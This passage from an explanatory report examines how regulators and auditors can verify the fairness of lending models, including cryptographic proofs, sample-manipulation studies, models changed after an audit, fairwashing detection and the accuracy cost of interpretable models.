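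Each proof also covers only one decision. If the bank approves favoured customers without using the model, those customers will not ask for proofs, and the refused applicants' proofs will still be valid. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses this with OATH, a system that guarantees that the organisation answers the vast majority of queries with the model it committed to. An auditor could get similar assurance by demanding proofs for a random sample of past decisions, including approvals. If one decision in 20 differed from the committed model's answer, checking 90 decisions would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that differed.

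Anyone can run these checks, which is an advantage over a conventional audit. Auditors have typically been for-profit organisations paid by the companies they audit, according to a summary of early work on proofs of training published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But someone still has to draw the sample and make sure the list of decisions is complete.

### Are the input data true?

A proof can be valid even when the applicant's record is wrong. If the bank's file puts an applicant in the wrong district, the proof will show that the model correctly refused someone from that district. ExpProof lets applicants see the record used in the proof, so they can spot a wrong address. They can't easily check a score that the bank bought from a credit agency. The proof would show how much the score counted, but not how the agency calculated it.

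The bank can also process the data before it reaches the model. For example, it might convert postcodes into a "regional risk index" and feed in only the index. An explanation based on the index would be genuine, and the proof valid, but the applicant would not learn that their postcode had counted against them. To prevent this, the proof would have to start from the original application form and cover every conversion.

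Fairness proofs have the same problem with whole datasets. In the mortgage data, a placeholder code that stood for no real quantity distorted both the proofs and the fairness figure. In response, Uddin and colleagues published a fixed cleaning rule that the bank would have to follow. They recommend that supervisors approve such rules in advance, because a bank that could choose its own rule might remove inconvenient cases.

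### Has anyone put this into practice?

No lender is publicly known to attach such proofs to its refusal letters. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs, and it rates the technique as still needing research, mainly because proofs for the largest AI models require so much computation. This matters less for credit models, which are far smaller. Lenders also have reason to wait because no rule requires a proof and a valid one could help an applicant sue.

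Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand. A bank could commit to its model in advance and produce a proof only when an applicant or regulator asked for one. For a constant stream of decisions, proving a random sample would take less computation than proving every decision.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. The bank runs its model in a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement that it performed the agreed calculation. Uddin and colleagues say this runs at close to normal speed and is easier to set up, but the examiner has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken such hardware before. It would leave the same gaps as a proof, because the hardware will also run a deceptive model correctly.

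A third approach hides the auditor's questions instead of the bank's model. In an ordinary fairness audit with 400 people, half from each group, a bank can hide a gap of 1 percentage point by changing two answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* proposes that the bank answer a much longer list of cases, from which the auditor secretly retrieves only some. A dishonest bank would have to falsify many more answers, and the auditor could detect this by including cases whose real answers were already known to the auditor. This needs far less computing than a zero-knowledge proof and no change to the model, but it tests the bank's decisions, not its explanations.

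## Is it better to test the decisions, or to require a readable model?

An auditor looking for discrimination usually does better to test an organisation's decisions than to study its explanations, but an applicant who wants a reason gains more from a readable model. An organisation can get around either approach by preparing its answers for an audit or by publishing a readable model while using a different one.

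### When a test makes the explanation redundant

Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can verify an organisation's explanations has little use for them. Even to check that an explanation is related to the organisation's model, the auditor must be able to send records to the model and see the answers. With that access, it can test for discrimination directly, by running its own set of records and comparing approval rates, or by changing one input and seeing whether the decision changes. The organisation has no reason to choose explanations that reveal discrimination, so the auditor should rely on its own tests instead.

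In the loan example, the postcode can decide a low earner's application. Two queries that differ only in whether the applicant lives in a marked district would show this, whatever reference data the bank used for its SHAP values.

More access doesn't make the bank's explanations more useful. An auditor with the source code and training data can confirm that the bank ran SHAP properly, but not that it chose the right settings. The auditor could retrain the model and generate its own explanations, but then it is running its own tests again.

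Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know everything an auditor can establish by querying a model. Truthful explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, as Yadav and colleagues found with decision trees, but only if the auditor has a separate reason to believe them.

### What an applicant still needs

A test of group outcomes doesn't help people contest a decision or do better next time, which are two purposes of an explanation. Suppose an auditor reports that the bank approves everyone outside the marked districts but only half of the people inside them. A refused applicant learns that living in a marked district counts against people in general, but not whether it counted in their own case or whether they would have been approved with a higher income.

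A group statistic can also miss individual errors. If the bank has the wrong address for one applicant, correcting it hardly changes the approval rate of a large group, but a letter that names the postcode could lead the applicant to the mistake. Applicants with no reasons at all are also less likely to know when to complain. This matters to auditors too, because users have brought most of the recently discovered problems with algorithms to light, according to Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*

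But an auditor could explain the decisions instead of the bank. Bordt and colleagues note that an auditor's tests may resemble an explanation method, and that what matters is who designs and runs them. An auditor could rerun an applicant's record with another postcode or a higher income and tell the applicant the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation from someone with no interest in hiding the postcode's effect. No regulator can do this by hand, though, for a lender that refuses 100,000 people. The bank could provide an automatic service for such queries, but it could also run that service on a different model from the one that makes its decisions.

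### Samples chosen to look fair

A test of decisions is only as good as the records the auditor sees. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, simulated an organisation that gives its auditor a sample of its records. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio,

$$DI = \frac{\text{approval rate of the less favoured group}}{\text{approval rate of the more favoured group}}$$

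and passes the organisation if the ratio is at least 0.8, a threshold from US guidelines on hiring. A bank that approves 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.5 and fails. A supervisory authority with the full dataset can check whether the sample is representative.

The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven datasets and altered samples to raise the ratio. They then applied seven statistical tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the auditor in Laberge and colleagues' experiments also used. Several of the others compared whole records instead of decisions alone. The simulated organisation knew the tests and could draw 100 samples for each target ratio. The table shows the highest ratio the organisation reached without failing any test.

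| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US population: employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| US population: income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US population: mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| US population: public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| US population: travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud (artificial data) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

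The organisation reached 0.8 on three datasets. Two of these, income and travel time, were already close to that threshold. In the fraud data, only about 1 per cent of cases are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains roughly 20 of them, and a few changes can equalise the groups. An honestly drawn sample with so few positive cases could also be far from the true ratio by chance.

Samples containing invented people, or real people with falsified decisions or group labels, were the easiest to catch. On three datasets, tests based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence rejected all of them. Samples that favoured some real records over others, or replaced one real record with another, passed more often. A sample designed to pass one kind of test could fail another, so Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining several. They consider sample size even more important, and on every dataset the larger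 sample left less room for manipulation.

These tests require an authority that holds the full dataset, which could calculate the true ratio itself. Checking the sample is therefore most useful for finding evidence that the organisation tried to deceive its auditor. To measure fairness, the auditor should use the full data or draw the sample itself. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) demonstrates that an organisation can also falsify its recorded scores, so even a complete list needs checking against an independent source.

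### Changing the model after the audit

A bank can also answer every question truthfully and then change its model. Godinot and colleagues study a set-up in which the bank first declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. The auditor, who knows which group each person belongs to, chooses records and sees the bank's decisions on them. The bank may then switch to any other model of the declared type. The new model must make the same decisions on the audited records, because the auditor could ask about those again.

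Godinot and colleagues measure how much the gap in approval rates could differ between two models that both fit the audited answers. The maximum is 2, the distance from a gap of 100 percentage points in favour of one group to a gap of 100 points in favour of the other. If the declared type of model can fit any pattern of answers, the possible difference is

$$2 - (a + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has checked. Checking a tenth of each group leaves a possible difference of 1.8. Only the number of people checked in each group matters, so no clever choice of questions can beat a random sample. An auditor who doesn't know the type of model is in the same position.

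The researchers tested four types of model on COMPAS, Adult Income and a dataset of 395 students, auditing a tenth of the records each time. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network) left little room for change. With some settings, tree-based models came close to the worst case on Adult Income and the student data, but not on COMPAS. The most accurate settings were mostly easy to audit, but a bank could usually switch to the hardest ones to audit and lose less than 1 per cent in accuracy.

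That figure is for the most accurate model with those settings. It doesn't include the accuracy the bank would lose by later switching to a more discriminatory one. In the worst case, the new model would approve everyone in one group and refuse everyone in the other, apart from the people already audited. Such a model would probably lose money, and anyone who compared the two groups' outcomes would notice. The results show how little a single audit guarantees, but they don't predict what a real bank would do.

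Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can widen the gap even if the auditor chooses the best possible records. They assume that the company can change any answer outside the audited set. The increase is then at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\; 0\right\}$$

Here $B$ is the number of audited records and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. $N$ is the number of decisions the company would have to reverse to make the gap as wide as possible, which equals the number of people refused in the favoured group plus the number approved in the other.

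The earlier bank approved 20 of 50 people in group A and 10 of 50 in group B, so $N$ is 30 + 10 = 40. If the auditor checks 10 of these 40 people, the bank can reverse its decisions about the other 30 and widen the gap by 30/50, from 20 points to 80. If the auditor checks all 40, the bank can't widen the gap. Verma and colleagues prove that their formula is exact for groups of equal size, and it reaches zero once $B$ equals $N$, although they conclude that a bigger audit reduces manipulation without eliminating it. For a lender with 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, preventing any widening would require checking 40,000 records, and the auditor would have to know which ones to pick.

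In the experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the company widened the gap by less than the formula predicts, because these models can't change each answer independently. The results of both studies also depend on the bank being able to replace its model unnoticed. A cryptographic commitment would prevent this, and repeated audits of recent decisions would limit it.

### What the auditor knows and the bank does not

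A bank that recognises an audit could answer it with a fairer model and keep the old one for its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, give the auditor a set of cases whose correct outcomes it already knows. The auditor flags the organisation if its answers are wrong too often to come from a competent model. The auditor sees only the answers, while the organisation sees all the questions before replying.

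They prove that the auditor has to keep its expectations secret. If the organisation knows which answers would seem plausible, it can always choose a set of answers that is both plausible and fair. Their proof assumes that such a set exists, since otherwise the auditor would know without an audit that the organisation was unfair.

Even when the auditor's expectations were secret, the simulated organisations could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The experiments covered predictions of employment from US census data and of details in photographs of celebrities, such as whether the person is smiling. The researchers tried audits of 100 to 5,000 records, and larger audits removed the room for manipulation in only one of four cases, detecting smiles. That task is easy, so an honest organisation's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can treat even a few extra ones as suspicious.

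Repayment is harder to predict. Suppose an auditor tolerates an error rate of 20 per cent because some honest models are that inaccurate, and the bank's model is wrong 15 per cent of the time. In an audit of 1,000 people, half from each group, the bank can replace 50 correct answers with wrong ones without exceeding the limit. If all 50 favour the disadvantaged group, they close a gap of 10 points between the groups. The auditor would also struggle to collect correct outcomes, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

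An auditor can avoid this problem by using a second source of decisions to compare what the organisation reported with what it did. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant differences between the data TikTok supplied through its official channel and what its public interface showed. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) works out how many such comparisons an auditor needs when the two sources don't match perfectly.

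In the main simulation, based on Adult Income, the audit data recorded each person's sex, but the second source had only first names. A simple rule inferred sex from names correctly for 94.2 per cent of people. Even an honest organisation would therefore show mismatches in about 6 per cent of comparisons, so only a higher rate counts as evidence of manipulation. To pass the audit, the simulated organisation had to turn about 32 per cent of women's refusals into approvals. With 127 comparisons in an audit of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70 per cent chance of detecting this. With about 340 comparisons, detection was practically certain, but fewer queries were left to measure the gap.

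(The 70 per cent is surprisingly low. By the paper's formula, an honest organisation should produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons and this one about 43, which would make detection almost certain. The formula may overstate the difference because the organisation altered only women's refusals.)

The organisation must not be able to influence the second source or the estimate of how many mismatches are normal. For a bank, the obvious second source is the letters that applicants have already received. Collecting them would take time, but the bank can't rewrite them.

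### Models that people can read

Another response is to stop using models that need a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, also recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible.

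An interpretable model is one whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a table of points. A more flexible kind is the additive model:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $b$ is a fixed starting score and $f_j$ is a curve showing how many points an applicant gets for each value of input $j$. A reader can plot every curve and look up the applicant's points on each.

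The bank in the loan example already has a readable model. If it published its two weights and the pass mark, the refused applicant could see that either a higher income or another postcode would have been enough. The bank could no longer hide the postcode's effect by leaving it out of its advice or by choosing convenient reference data.

This works only if applicants see the points themselves. LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations of this bank's model even though it is a single line of arithmetic, so a bank with a readable model could still send a misleading list of "main factors".

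### What a readable model leaves open

A reader can't see from a published points table that most people in the marked districts belong to one ethnic group. Somebody still has to compare outcomes between groups to find that out. Rules that leave out race can also reproduce most of a race-based model's decisions, as they did in the bail study.

As in X-hacking, a bank can search among equally accurate readable models for the one that looks best. Even if it uses the model it publishes, it may have rejected another that treated the groups more equally.

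The bank could also publish one model and decide with another. Applicants can check for this without access to the bank's computers by working out their own scores from the published table. If the bank refuses an applicant whose score passes, it didn't follow the table. But if the bank approves favoured customers with failing scores, they are unlikely to report it.

Publication also has drawbacks. Imitators can learn exactly what to claim, and a table with hundreds of inputs is hard to read in practice. A bank might therefore show the full table to a regulator and give applicants only the points for their own record, but applicants then couldn't work out what the bank would have decided with different data. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than complex ones, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with an organisation that wanted to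 deceive.

### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

*Interpretable Machine Learning* says that readable models aren't generally less accurate, and that most methods perform similarly on data in tables, the usual form of loan data. More recent comparisons show a modest loss of accuracy on average. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, ranked the explainable boosting machine (EBM) below the main kinds of boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. The EBM is an additive model that can also use some pairs of inputs.

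The benchmark uses Elo ratings, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. After tuning, and with several versions combined, EBM scored 1,292, XGBoost 1,446, and LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, 1,532. LightGBM should therefore beat EBM on about four in five datasets.

The ratings show how often a method wins but not by how much. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4 per cent less error than EBM, and 7.6 to 9.1 per cent less than the boosted trees. So for every 100 units of error from EBM, the readable model, boosted trees would produce about 93. For yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark measures how well a model ranks cases, so these figures can't be converted directly into a number of wrong loan decisions.

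The gap between readable models and the top-performing models has probably grown since then. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) reported a ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, in which a newer model, Kumo-Tabular, was well ahead of most others. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

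The average difference in accuracy is a poor guide for a particular lender. EBM was the best of all the methods on one *TabArena* dataset, but an additive model will do badly if the outcome depends on complicated combinations of inputs. A lender can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own data, and a regulator could ask for that comparison before allowing the complex one. If the difference is small, the lender has little reason to object to a readable model. If the readable model is much less accurate, requiring it would also harm some applicants, because it will refuse more people who would have repaid or approve more who can't.

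### What access does each remedy need?

| Remedy | Access it needs | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing approval rates | A complete list of past outputs, with each person's group | Missing or falsified records |
| Changing one input at a time | Queries that the auditor chooses | A different model for the auditor |
| Comparing two sources | Answers to the audit and decisions collected elsewhere | A second source that the organisation can influence |
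| Checking a decision against a readable model | The published points or rules and the applicant's own record | Favours to people who won't complain |
| Investigating how the organisation built its model | Model weights, source code and training data | Defensible choices made for a bad reason |
| Confirming which model is in use | Inspection on site, or a commitment and proofs about real decisions | Decisions made outside the inspected system |

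Query access is the least intrusive way to test how a model treats a particular person, but Godinot and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough for regulation. They want regulators to have more access to the models, or to explore certificates that an organisation produces and an auditor can check with little effort. Bordt and colleagues warn that even with full access, an auditor may lack the staff to rerun and retrain a system that a large team built, and that the organisation could still have shaped the result through its choice of data, inputs and settings.

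An inspector on site can check whether the bank is running the model it disclosed, but cannot tell which model it uses after the visit. Permanent records, such as those Earnest agreed to keep in its settlement with Massachusetts, cover a longer period, and comparing them with a sample of applicants' letters would help to show whether they are genuine.

A readable model makes several of these checks easier. An auditor can recalculate scores from a points table without special software. Godinot and colleagues also found that linear models left little room for manipulation on the larger datasets they tested. Applicants benefit most, because they can check their own refusals with a published table and their own data. With a complex model, the same check requires an auditor who has access to the model.
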